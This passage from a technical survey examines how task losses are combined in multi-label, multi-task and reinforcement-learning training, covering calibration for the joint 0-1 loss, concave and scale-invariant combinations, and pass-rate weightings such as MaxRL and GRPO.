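Wu and Zhu use the hard maximum, training on the largest task loss of each example. They leave open whether this is enough to find the likeliest label vector. In general it is not, for the same reason as with the Crammer-Singer loss. Here the label vector given by the signs of the scores corresponds to the top class, and the smallest absolute score corresponds to that class's lead over the runner-up. If no label vector has a probability above 1/2, setting all scores to zero is optimal, so minimizing the risk does not identify the likeliest vector. If one vector has a probability above 1/2, small scores with its signs give a lower risk than zero scores, and scores with any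 other signs do not. The hard maximum therefore finds the likeliest vector reliably only where the plain sum also finds it.

On real data, with limited models and samples, Wu and Zhu got mixed results. They trained linear models with the hinge loss on six datasets, using three-fold cross-validation. These are the percentages of examples with every label right:

| Dataset | Number of labels | Sum | Hard maximum |
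|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 | 47.1 | 39.6 |
| Emotions | 6 | 28.8 | 24.0 |
| Scene | 6 | 62.8 | 51.5 |
| Enron | 53 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| RCV1 (subset) | 101 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Bibtex | 159 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

They explain the pattern with bounds on how far the error on new examples can exceed the training loss. The allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to T for the sum but only to √T for the maximum, so the maximum should do better when there are many labels. They admit that the bounds are probably close to or above 1 in practice, which would make them uninformative as numbers. The case for the maximum rests on two datasets, and the gain is large only on RCV1.

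### Why T scores are too few for a convex loss

Using a different convex formula would not fix the example in general. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, define the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest number of scores on which some convex surrogate is calibrated for it, allowing any rule for turning scores into decisions. For the 0-1 loss with n classes, this dimension is exactly n − 1.

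Under the joint 0-1 loss, each of the 2^T label vectors counts as a separate class, so the dimension is 2^T − 1, which is 3 for two tasks and 1,023 for ten. For the Hamming loss, the dimension is at most T, so one score per task is enough.

Counting equations shows why. Start with all 2^T label vectors equally likely, and suppose the scores s minimise the convex surrogate's conditional risk. Let g_y be the gradient of the loss at s when the true label vector is y (at a kink, a suitable subgradient). At a minimum the gradients cancel, so

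Σ_y P(y) g_y = 0.

We want a non-zero change v_y in the probabilities that keeps this equation true. The gradients have T components, which gives T conditions, and the changes must also add up to zero. The 2^T unknowns outnumber these T + 1 conditions when T is at least 2, so a non-zero solution exists.

Because the surrogate is convex, cancelling gradients are enough for a minimum. The same scores s are therefore optimal for P + εv and for P − εv, for any small ε. The likeliest vectors under the first distribution are those with the largest v_y, and under the second those with the smallest. They differ, since v adds up to zero without being zero everywhere. Whatever decision a rule attaches to s, it is wrong for at least one of the two distributions. (Ramaswamy and Agarwal also cover surrogates that have no exact minimiser.)

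For the sum and the smooth maximum of two logistic losses, the labels tend to agree in one of the two distributions and disagree in the other. In the first, (+,+) and (−,−) have probability 0.3 each, and (+,−) and (−,+) have probability 0.2 each. In the second, these probabilities are swapped. In both distributions, each task's label is equally likely to be + or −, and both surrogates have their minimum at scores of zero.

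### Buying calibration with more scores

One solution is to keep the loss convex and add scores. For two tasks, one extra score is enough. Each label vector gets the total s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + s₁₂y₁y₂, and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy over the four totals. The interaction score s₁₂ lets the model represent labels that tend to agree or disagree. Without it, the four-class cross-entropy is the sum of the two task cross-entropies.

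Conditional random fields work this way, and *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* describes their log-loss as a surrogate for the joint loss. With one score for each of ten tasks and one for each pair, the model has 55 scores, far fewer than the 1,023 needed to represent every joint distribution. It can represent only those that pairwise interactions describe. The usual structured SVM for this target applies the Crammer-Singer loss to the 2^T label vectors. Adding scores does not fix its calibration problem when no vector has a probability above 1/2.

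Wu and Zhu mention the *probabilistic classifier chain* as a way to estimate the joint distribution. It predicts the tasks in order, using the labels of earlier tasks as additional inputs. Task t needs a score for each of the 2^(t−1) possible histories of earlier labels. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + …, or 2^T − 1, which is the minimum that Ramaswamy and Agarwal found. The training loss is still a sum of T cross-entropies, because each example uses only the scores for the histories that match its own labels.

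The difficulty moves to prediction. In the two-task example, a perfectly trained chain learns that task 1 is positive with probability 0.4, and that task 2 is positive with probability 1 after a + and 0.5 after a −. Choosing the more likely label one task at a time gives − for task 1 and a tie for task 2, so the resulting vector has probability 0.3. Comparing complete vectors finds (+,+), which has probability 0.4, but in the worst case this requires checking all 2^T vectors.

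Nueve and colleagues spread the scores over several models that each compare pairs of outcomes. For four label vectors, this takes three to six models with two scores each. Each model has fewer scores than the lower bound, but together they use more than a single model would need.

### A nonconvex surrogate that needs only T scores

The other way out is to give up convexity. Let qₜ(yₜ) be the probability that the model assigns to label yₜ on task t, and let Q(y) be the product of these probabilities over all tasks. Passing an example's summed cross-entropy through 1 − e^(−ℓ) gives

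1 − exp(−Σₜ ℓₜ) = 1 − Q(y).

This is the expected joint 0-1 loss of a model that draws each label at random from its own probabilities. The same function turned a single logistic loss into the sigmoid loss. Applying it to each task's loss and then adding the results would give the expected number of wrong labels, which (−,+) minimises in the example. Applying it to the sum of the losses instead gives a surrogate that is calibrated for the joint loss.

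The proof takes one input at a time. Let P(y) be the true probability of label vector y and P\* the largest of these probabilities. The conditional surrogate risk is 1 − Σ_y P(y)Q(y). A weighted average of the P(y) cannot exceed P\*, and extreme scores bring it as close to P\* as desired, so the lowest approachable risk is 1 − P\*. Since the Q(y) add up to 1,

excess surrogate risk = P\* − Σ_y P(y)Q(y) = Σ_y Q(y)(P\* − P(y)).

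No term in the last sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the predicted vector ŷ. The model predicts the likelier label on every task, so each of the T factors in Q(ŷ) is at least 1/2, and Q(ŷ) is at least 2^(−T). The joint excess error at this input is P\* − P(ŷ). Averaging over inputs gives

joint excess error ≤ 2^T × excess surrogate risk.

The bound on the joint excess error is linear in the excess surrogate risk, but for T tasks its factor is 2^T, which is 4 for two tasks and 1,024 for ten. No smaller factor works in general. Suppose the scores are barely different from zero, the predicted label vector never occurs, and all other label vectors are equally likely. The joint excess error is then 1/(2^T − 1), and the excess surrogate risk is 2^(−T) times that.

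That worst case needs a near-tie among a huge number of label vectors. Suppose instead that the likeliest vector y\* leads every other by at least δ. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least one factor of Q(y\*) is 1/2 or less, so the model puts at least half its probability on other vectors. The excess surrogate risk at that input is at least δ/2, and therefore

joint excess error ≤ (2/δ) × excess surrogate risk,

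whatever the number of tasks. With ten tasks and δ = 0.1, the factor falls from 1,024 to 20.

Doubling 1 − Q(y) gives an upper bound on the joint 0-1 loss, because Q(y) is at most 1/2 if any task is wrong. The table compares this bound with the others, using logistic task losses:

| Combination of task losses | Scaled bound with ten scores of zero | Best scores in the two-task example | Prediction |
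|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | −0.41 and 0.85 | (−,+) |
| Smooth maximum | 3.46 | −0.18 and 0.60 | (−,+) |
| Hard maximum | 1 | 0 and 0 | None favoured |
| 1 − Q | 2.00 | Both as large as possible | (+,+) |

### Plateaus, local optima and small gradients

In the two-task example, write p and q for the probabilities of + that the model gives to tasks 1 and 2. The product-form risk is then

0.7 + 0.3p − 0.4pq.

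The risk is lowest at p = q = 1, where it is 0.6. But if p = 0, the risk is 0.7 for every q. When q is below 0.75, raising p slightly from 0 increases the risk, so that part of the edge is a flat local optimum.

Finite scores never reach the edge exactly, so gradient descent with very small steps escapes from it here. Starting from scores of zero, the score for task 1 first falls to about −0.29, then starts to rise once q passes 0.75. It is back at zero after about 64 units of time. Starting from scores of −5 and 0, the score for task 1 takes roughly 8,600 units to reach zero, because task 2 receives almost no gradient while p is close to zero.

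For other distributions, the product form has local optima that gradient descent cannot escape. Let (+,+) have probability 0.55 and (−,−) have 0.45. The sum of cross-entropies is convex, and minimising it gives (+,+) from any starting point. Under the product form, gradient descent from two equal scores below −0.2 ends at (−,−). So optimisation can fail with the product form where it succeeds with the convex sum, even though the sum is not calibrated for the joint loss in general.

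Another problem is that the gradient of 1 − Q starts out very small. By the chain rule, it equals Q times the gradient of the summed cross-entropy. An untrained model gives each label a probability of about 1/2, so the gradient starts at about a thousandth of the size of the cross-entropy gradient with ten tasks, and about a millionth with 20. With the 159 labels of Bibtex, Q would be about 10^(−48), too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Computing with logarithms avoids rounding Q to zero, but the gradient is still tiny.

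As with the sigmoid loss, a larger step size does not correct the imbalance between examples. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on all ten tasks of one example and 0.6 on all ten tasks of another. With cross-entropy, the gradient on each score is four times as large for the second example as for the first. With the product form, it is about 14 times as large for the first as for the second. This is partly reasonable, because if the model has no hope of getting one task right, improving the example's other tasks does not reduce the joint loss. But early in training the product is small for nearly every example, so even examples the model could learn to get right receive small gradients.

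An obvious remedy is to train on the sum first and switch later. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.98 on each of 100 tasks, Q is already 0.13. The switch also works in the two-task example. Starting from the minimiser of the sum, the first score falls slightly, from −0.41 to −0.42, and then rises past zero. But a good starting point does not remove the local optima, so the switch is not guaranteed to work in general.

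Softening the function is less promising. Replacing 1 − Q by (1 − Q^r)/r, with r between 0 and 1, applies the generalised cross-entropy to a whole example. With r = 0.7 and ten tasks, the initial gradient is 1/128 of the cross-entropy gradient instead of 1/1,024, but the softened loss is no longer calibrated for the joint loss. For the two distributions in which the labels tend to agree or tend to disagree, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it has its minimum at scores of zero in both cases. The same happens for every r below 1 if the two probabilities are close enough together. Every member of this family is calibrated for a single binary task, but only r = 1 is calibrated for the joint loss with two or more tasks.

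### A 2026 family of multi-label surrogates

The product form also appears in a more general surrogate. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) allows any loss for predicting one label vector when another is true. Its surrogate is a weighted sum with one term for each possible label vector y′, and the weight is larger when predicting y′ would incur a smaller loss. A parameter τ sets the form of the term, which before weighting is −ln Q(y′) at τ = 0, (1 − Q(y′)^τ)/τ for τ between 0 and 1, and 1 − Q(y′) at τ = 1.

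For the joint 0-1 loss and τ = 1, the terms other than 1 − Q(y) add up to a constant, so this surrogate is the product form. Their bound has the same factor of 2^T and includes minimizability gaps for restricted sets of models. The short proof above also extends to arbitrary costs at τ = 1 if we replace each prediction's probability of error with its expected cost.

Their theorem that the surrogate is consistent for every cost is false for the joint loss at τ = 0. There, −ln Q(y′) is a sum over tasks, so the whole surrogate splits into a separate convex term for each task. At its minimum in the two-task example, + has probability 0.498 on task 1 and 0.504 on task 2. The prediction is therefore (−,+), which has a joint excess error of 0.1 even though the excess surrogate risk is zero. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's lower bound also rules out consistency for the joint loss, since the surrogate is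 convex and uses only T scores.

The mistake in the proof is a step that moves probability between two label vectors and leaves the others unchanged. This step requires some model in the set to produce the new probabilities. But with one score per task, Q is always a product, and changing one factor changes the probability of at least half the label vectors.

The error does not affect the metrics Mohri and Zhong designed the method for, such as the F-measure, which balances missed labels against false alarms. They turn each metric into a cost summed over labels, and for such costs the τ = 0 surrogate favours the label with the lower cost on every task. The additive form also lets them compute the sum over all 2^T vectors in time proportional to T. On MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, their method reached an F-measure of 0.701, pooled over all labels, compared with 0.696 for summed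 cross-entropy. On the Reuters-21578 news articles, the figures were 0.863 and 0.847. They did not report the share of examples with every label right.

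## Which combination of task losses best tracks average accuracy?

If a clerk can correct each wrong answer on an invoice separately, ten wrong answers take ten times as much work to fix as one, so the target is the average of the task errors instead of the joint 0-1 loss. A fully flexible model that minimises the sum of calibrated task losses makes the best decision on every task. The choice of combination matters when the model is too limited to minimise every task loss at once, or when training stops before every loss has reached its minimum.

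### A square root for every task

Let Rₜ be the excess error on task t and Sₜ the excess surrogate risk. With the logistic loss, Rₜ ≤ √(2Sₜ) on each task. To bound the average excess error, we can average these task bounds, or we can average the risks first and take one square root at the end. The square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

average of Rₜ ≤ average of √(2Sₜ) ≤ √(2 × average of Sₜ).

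| Excess logistic risks of two tasks | Average of the task bounds | Bound from the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The two bounds agree when all tasks have the same excess risk. They differ most when one of the T tasks has all the excess risk, which makes the bound from the average risk √T times as large as the other, or about 3.2 times with ten tasks. The argument works for any calibrated loss, because the inverse of its convex transfer function is concave. With the hinge loss, the transfer function is linear, so both bounds equal the average excess hinge risk.

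This derivation suggests minimising the sum of the √Sₜ instead of the sum of the Sₜ. But a tighter bound does not always select the better model, as two comparisons show:

| Comparison | Model | Excess logistic risks | Sum | Sum of square roots | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.041 and 0 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.100 |
| 1 | B | 0.016 and 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.251 | 0.125 |
| 2 | C | 0.082 and 0 | 0.082 | 0.287 | 0.200 |
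| 2 | D | 0.036 and 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.378 | 0 |

In comparison 1, choosing the less likely label raises the probability of error by t = 0.4 on half of each task's inputs and by t = 0.25 on the other half. Model A slightly favors the less likely label on the t = 0.4 inputs in one task, and model B does so on the t = 0.25 inputs in both tasks. The sum of square roots correctly selects A, while the plain sum selects B.

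In comparison 2, t is 0.4 everywhere. Model C narrowly picks the less likely label on every input of one task. Model D picks the likelier label everywhere but gives it a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.7. The plain sum correctly ranks Model D, the more accurate model, above Model C, but the sum of square roots does not.

The square root is the worst case, but under the noise conditions described earlier, a higher power of S replaces it. As that power approaches 1, the derived combination approaches a plain sum, or a weighted sum if the tasks' constants differ.

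### The unknown minimum and the neglected task

Calculating Sₜ requires the task's lowest achievable loss, which is unknown when labels are noisy. A plain sum of losses doesn't need this number, because subtracting a constant from each task's loss doesn't change the gradients, but a sum of square roots does need it. Suppose two tasks each have an excess risk of 0.04, but noise makes the lowest achievable loss 0.61 on the first and 0 on the second. The correct objective gives their gradients equal weight. Taking square roots of the raw losses, 0.65 and 0.04, gives the noisy task only 20% of the total weight, and taking logarithms gives it 6%.

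Training a separate model on each task gives an estimate of the lowest achievable loss on that task, but the estimate is usually too high. If the shared model reaches a lower loss than the separate model, the estimated excess risk is negative and has no real square root.

Training on a concave objective can also make one task worse. Suppose the model can trade one task against the other along the line S₁ + S₂ = 0.08. The plain sum is constant along this line, but the average of the task bounds is 0.28 in the middle and 0.20 at either end, so training on the average pushes all the remaining risk onto one task. That task's bound rises from 0.28 to 0.40. This is acceptable if only the average matters, but not if the model has to perform well on each task.

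### How each combination divides the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of any smooth combination is a weighted sum of the task gradients. The weight on each task is the derivative of the combination with respect to that task's loss. For two tasks with excess risks of 0.01 and 0.09, the shares are:

| Combination | Weight on a task, up to a constant | Share at 0.01 | Share at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
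| Plain sum | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Sum of square roots | 1/√S | 75% | 25% |
| Sum of logarithms | 1/S | 90% | 10% |
| Smooth maximum, temperature τ = 0.05 | e^(S/τ) | 17% | 83% |

The concave combinations give more weight to the task that is already close to its optimum. For the square root, this is justified because lowering a task's excess risk by 0.001 reduces the bound on its error by 0.0073 when the excess risk starts at 0.01, but by only 0.0024 when it starts at 0.09. The weight grows without limit as the excess risk approaches zero, so a practical version needs a small constant under the root.

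The sum of the logarithms of the losses has the same minimisers as their geometric mean. If it is computed on excess risks, it falls towards minus infinity when any one task's excess risk approaches zero, no matter how bad the other tasks are. Using raw losses with a positive minimum avoids this, but has the weighting problem described above.

The smooth maximum of the task losses, also called the smooth Tchebycheff combination, is suited to reducing the error on the worst task. Because the transfer function is increasing, minimising the largest excess risk also minimises the largest error bound. The smooth maximum can be inefficient for improving average accuracy, because a hard task keeps contributing most of the gradient even if it barely improves.

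For the concave combinations, some fixed weighted sum always does equally well. Let G be a concave, increasing function of the task losses, L\* the losses of the model that minimises G, and w the derivatives of G at L\*. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any other achievable losses L,

G(L\*) ≤ G(L) ≤ G(L\*) + Σₜ wₜ(Lₜ − L\*ₜ).

The last sum is therefore never negative, so L\* also minimises the weighted sum with weights w. This requires finite derivatives, so with square roots no task may have an excess risk of exactly zero. A sum of square roots or logarithms can remove the need to search for good weights, but it can't reach a better trade-off than the best fixed weights. The smooth maximum is convex, so this proof doesn't cover it, and it can reach points on the non-convex part of the Pareto front that no weighted sum reaches.

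### Does scale invariance require a logarithm?

Practitioners often use logarithms for a different reason, to keep the choice of units from affecting training. If a model predicts both depth and object classes, switching depth from metres to centimetres can multiply the depth loss by 100. Depth would then dominate training under a plain sum of the losses, whereas the switch only adds a constant to a sum of their logarithms.

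Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, propose an objective with this invariance. They apply an increasing function g to every task loss and define the merit of a model θ as

u(θ) = sup over θ′ of minₜ [g(Lₜ(θ)) − g(Lₜ(θ′))].

This is the largest improvement, measured after applying g, that another model θ′ could make on all tasks at once. It is zero exactly when no other model lowers every task's loss, a condition called weak Pareto optimality.

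The paper's theorem says that g must be a logarithm, up to a constant factor and an added constant. This holds under the paper's formal definition of scale invariance, which requires that rescaling the losses change u by at most a constant. As worded, however, the theorem requires only that the optimal solution not depend on the scale of the losses, and that version is false. For every increasing g, the optimal solutions are the weakly Pareto optimal models, and rescaling the losses doesn't change which models those are.

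Even then, the published proof needs a repair. It considers the case where all losses but one are constant. No model can improve a constant loss, so u is zero everywhere and the case places no restriction on g.

A different case works. Give all tasks the same loss and multiply it by c. If x is the current loss and y the lowest possible one, u is g(x) − g(y) before rescaling and g(cx) − g(cy) afterwards. Both are zero at x = y, so they can't differ by any other constant, and

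g(cx) − g(cy) = g(x) − g(y).

Setting y = 1 shows that g turns products into sums, apart from a constant, and the only increasing functions that do so are logarithms.

Scale invariance corrects for task losses measured in different units. If every task uses the logistic loss, the losses already share a scale and a transfer function, and the argument for average accuracy leads to a square root of the excess risk rather than a scale-invariant combination.

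Chen and colleagues train with u by replacing the minimum with a smooth one and updating two copies of the model. One copy, θ′, is updated to improve on all tasks, and the other, θ, follows more slowly. The weight on the gradient of ln Lₜ is proportional to (Lₜ(θ′)/Lₜ(θ))^(1/τ), so the tasks that θ′ improves least get the most weight. If θ′ halves one of two losses and leaves the other unchanged, the weights are 0.33 and 0.67 at τ = 1, but 0.48 and 0.52 at τ = 10, close to the equal weights of the geometric mean. Performance was stable for τ between 1 and 10. Their convergence theorem requires a penalty that keeps the two copies close together, but they set this penalty to zero in all experiments.

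### Mixed scores and accuracy

SIMS had the best overall score on three image benchmarks. That score averages relative improvements over a baseline network, across quantities as different as pixel accuracy and depth error. The results on indoor scenes (NYUv2) and street scenes (Cityscapes), in percent, look different when pixel accuracy stands alone:

| Combination | NYUv2, mixed score | NYUv2, pixel accuracy | Cityscapes, mixed score | Cityscapes, pixel accuracy |
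|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 22.34 | 84.21 | 19.59 | 97.02 |
| Geometric mean | 23.95 | 84.44 | 29.97 | 96.88 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 23.81 | 83.87 | 30.33 | 96.95 |
| SIMS | 25.44 | 84.70 | 30.78 | 96.90 |

On Cityscapes, equal weights gave the highest pixel accuracy. SIMS gained 11 points on the mixed score because it cut the relative depth error from 41.3 to 24.9. The geometric mean achieved most of that gain. On the third benchmark, PASCAL-Context, the mixed scores were 6.53 for equal weights, 8.54 for the geometric mean and 10.04 for SIMS.

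Chen and colleagues also tried other functions g within their method, using a smaller network on NYUv2. The mixed score was 1.61 points lower with a square root than with the logarithm, 2.80 lower with no transformation and 5.09 lower with a square. Pixel accuracy was nearly the same with the logarithm (76.72%), the square root (76.80%) and no transformation (76.68%). These experiments support using logarithms to balance unlike losses, but they give little evidence about average accuracy. They also don't test the square root of the excess risk, because Chen and colleagues applied the square root to the raw loss.

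Chen and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly by rescaling the two losses of a synthetic problem in seven ways. The final solutions had a variance of 57.3 with equal weights and 0.02 with either SIMS or the geometric mean. In another run, the geometric mean got stuck in local optima away from the Pareto front, so scale invariance did not guarantee a good solution.

### Normalising gradients instead of losses

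*DiBS-MTL*, the method in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, is unaffected by increasing nonlinear transformations of the task losses, as well as by changes of units. Its one-step version divides each task's gradient by its length and adds the resulting unit vectors. Replacing a loss L with h(L), for any h with a positive slope, multiplies its gradient by h′(L), and the division cancels that factor.

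Suppose a task's excess risk is S = aδ², where δ is the distance of the parameters from that task's optimum. The gradient of S has length 2aδ = 2√(aS), so dividing the gradient by its length gives the gradient of √S times 1/√a. Near such an optimum, normalising the gradients is therefore the same as minimising a weighted sum of the √Sₜ, and it doesn't require knowing the lowest achievable loss. The equivalence is exact only when the loss curves equally in all directions, which is rarely true of neural networks.

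The paper's most relevant test uses Meta-World MT10, in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks. The measure is the share of tasks completed, which is close to average accuracy. The experimenters ran each method as usual, then changed the reward of a single task with a steep increasing function, such as the exponential:

| Method | Rewards unchanged | "Reach" changed | "Window open" changed | "Peg insert" changed |
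|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DiBS-MTL, one step | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

FAMO adjusts the task weights so that the slowest-improving task catches up. Nash-MTL treats each update as a bargain between tasks. It performed best with unchanged rewards, completing 97% of tasks, but its training became unstable in all three settings with altered rewards.

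DiBS-MTL is much more robust to badly scaled rewards, but not the most accurate method when the rewards are reasonably scaled. Its success rate also changes when the rewards are transformed, because the algorithm fits its losses to the rewards it collects, so transforming a reward is not the same as transforming a loss. On NYUv2, where rewards play no role, pixel accuracy was 66.6% to 67.1% with different versions of DiBS-MTL and 65.6% with the plain sum of losses.

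### Well-tuned weighted sums

The proof above predicts that fixed weights can match any concave combination if someone finds the right ones. *AutoScale* compares searched weights with 11 other multi-task methods. The table shows the average change in performance relative to separate single-task models, with positive numbers meaning a loss of performance, in percent:

| Method | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | NuScenes |
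|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.97 | 10.62 | 1.14 |
| Best of 20 weight settings | −6.73 | −1.42 | −0.44 |
| FairGrad | −6.35 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | −0.29 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| AutoScale, best-conditioned gradients | −5.67 | −0.03 | −0.37 |

NuScenes is a large driving dataset. FairGrad adjusts the tasks' gradients at every step. The searched weights scored best on all three datasets. They also had the highest pixel accuracy on NYUv2, 68.60%, compared with 67.10% for equal weights and 66.34% for smooth Tchebycheff.

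The comparison is biased towards the searched weights, because the paper reports the best of 20 trials. The search also takes 20 training runs, whereas AutoScale takes one, estimating the weights during the first fifth of the run and then keeping them fixed.

Of 19 weight settings, the better ones gave the tasks gradients of similar length. DiBS-MTL makes these lengths equal, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from weights that a fixed sum could also use. The AutoScale scores again mix accuracy with depth and regression errors, so none of these image studies shows which combination is best for average accuracy alone.

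### Prompts as tasks

Training language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a cleaner case. The model samples answers to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and a program checks whether each answer is correct. Each prompt is a small task whose pass rate p is the probability of a correct answer. The average pass rate, called *pass@1*, is the average accuracy, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises it directly.

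A surrogate can still help with optimisation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes *MaxRL*, which aims to maximise the average of ln p, where p is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. This is equivalent to minimising the average log loss ℓ = −ln p over whole answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead minimises the sum of 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is concave in ℓ, so it favours prompts the model already answers well.

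The logarithm is hard to estimate when p is small, because most prompts then yield no correct samples. MaxRL samples N answers, sums the gradients of ln(answer probability) over the K correct ones, and divides by K, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning divides the same sum by N. If K is zero, MaxRL makes no update.

A short calculation gives the resulting objective. The correct answers are random draws from the model's correct answers, so their average gradient is, in expectation, the gradient of ln p, or ∇p/p. At least one of N answers is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore

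[(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p] ∇p.

This is the gradient of the truncated series for the log loss, cut off after N terms. More samples thus bring the objective closer to ln p instead of only reducing noise. (The practical version subtracts a baseline to reduce noise and corresponds to N − 1 terms.)

Other methods also effectively weight each prompt's ∇p. The widely used *GRPO* divides each reward's deviation from its group mean by the group's standard deviation. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^k, so its weight on ∇p is the derivative, k(1 − p)^(k−1).

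| Objective | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL with 16 terms | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Average of ln p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | about 10^(−13) |

The GRPO weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, which is concave below p = 1/2 and convex above it. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) uses this function, an arc length, to choose training prompts, and points out that any rule for sampling prompts also changes the objective GRPO maximises.

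### What changed when the pass rate was transformed

MaxRL improved both average accuracy and pass@k. On ImageNet, where exact cross-entropy training is possible, MaxRL nearly matched that training with enough samples, while ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved from its low initial pass rates. In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat *RLOO*, a standard method for maximising the average pass rate, with 128 samples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

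The largest test used language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in 7 of 8 settings. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO.

Directly maximising pass@k can lower average accuracy. The objective largely ignores prompts that the model often gets right. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a prompt correctly with probability p = 0.5. With k = 10 samples, the chance that all ten are wrong is below 1 in 1,000. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first optimising pass@k through reinforcement learning. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) does so by transforming the rewards of a group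 of samples, so existing algorithms need little modification.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how optimizing pass@k can reduce pass@1. On any single prompt, the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction, so improving one improves the other. But prompts share parameters, so an update that helps one prompt can hurt others. Suppose nine prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and one has 0.1, and a small update raises the hard prompt's rate by ε but lowers each easy one's by ε/2. The average pass rate falls by 0.35ε, but average pass@8 rises by about 0.38ε because it barely changes on the easy prompts.

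They observed this in training. After 500 steps of maximising pass@8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@8 on held-out mathematics problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7% (averages over five runs). The cosine similarity between the two objectives' gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25, so the objectives increasingly conflicted.

MaxRL also emphasises hard prompts, but its weight on an easy prompt stays at about 1 or higher, which may be why it did not reduce pass@1 in its experiments. In principle, it could still reduce pass@1. For example, if one model has a pass rate of 0.9 on nine prompts and 0.001 on a tenth, and another has 0.6 on all ten, the average of ln p is higher for the second model, although its average accuracy is 60% and the first model's is 81%.

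A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the difference between objectives explicit. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy for pass@k then raises the probability of correct answers by a factor that depends on the prompt. For a penalty of strength β, setting the derivative to zero gives

new odds of success = old odds × e^(k(1 − p)^(k−1)/β),

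where p is the new pass rate. With β = 0.1, maximising pass@8 raises a pass rate of 0.01 to 0.35, but a pass rate of 0.5 only to 0.56. Maximising the average pass rate raises both above 0.99. These figures assume that the model can adjust each prompt independently.

### The best weight for one step and for many

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives the average of ln p. Larger steps can make one value of γ look better than another, so Zheng compares updates of equal length. If prompts don't interfere with each other, the improvement in a metric v(p) from a short step is proportional to

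Σ v′(p) w(p) ‖∇p‖² / √(Σ w(p)² ‖∇p‖²),

where w is the weight and the sums run over prompts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when w is proportional to v′. For average accuracy v′ = 1, so the best single step uses equal weights, and no nonlinear function of the pass rate can improve on it.

Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 0.01 and 0.5, each with its own score s and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The expression is 0.250 for equal weights and 0.122 for the weights 1/p, so a short step on the average pass rate gains about twice as much accuracy as an equally short step on the average log pass rate. But the step on the average pass rate barely improves the hard prompt. As with the sigmoid and logistic losses, raising that prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long with equal weights as with the weights 1/p at the same learning rate. Training on the logarithm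 therefore gains less accuracy at first, but it improves prompts that would otherwise stay unsolved.

Noise complicates the choice of γ, because a large γ amplifies groups of samples in which only one or two answers are correct. Zheng therefore chooses γ by weighing the expected gain against the variance of the update, but tests this only on stylised examples. *CurveRL* (2026) treats ordinary reinforcement learning, GRPO and MaxRL as different attitudes to risk, and argues that no function of the pass rate is best without a specific design goal. Even when the goal is average accuracy, the best function depends on how long training lasts and how strongly the prompts interfere with one another.

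## Can the combination be learned from data?

A designer can search for a combination instead of choosing one by hand. A model with parameters W trains on a combined loss, and an outer procedure adjusts the combining function's parameters φ to lower the main loss on held-out examples. This is called a *bilevel* problem, with W set at the inner level and φ at the outer level.

Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, used this set-up for a main task with K auxiliary tasks, which matter only as far as they help the main one. Their method, *AuxiLearn*, feeds the losses of a single example into a small neural network g and trains the model on the sum over examples of

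ℓ_main + g(ℓ_main, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K).

The outer loss is the plain main loss on a small held-out set, which comes out of the training data.

### The implicit gradient

The held-out loss does not contain φ. It depends on φ only because a different φ leads training to a different W. Write T for the training loss, A for the held-out loss and W\*(φ) for the trained model. At the end of training the gradient of T with respect to W is zero, and it stays zero as φ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

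H × dW\*/dφ + ∂(∇T)/∂φ = 0,

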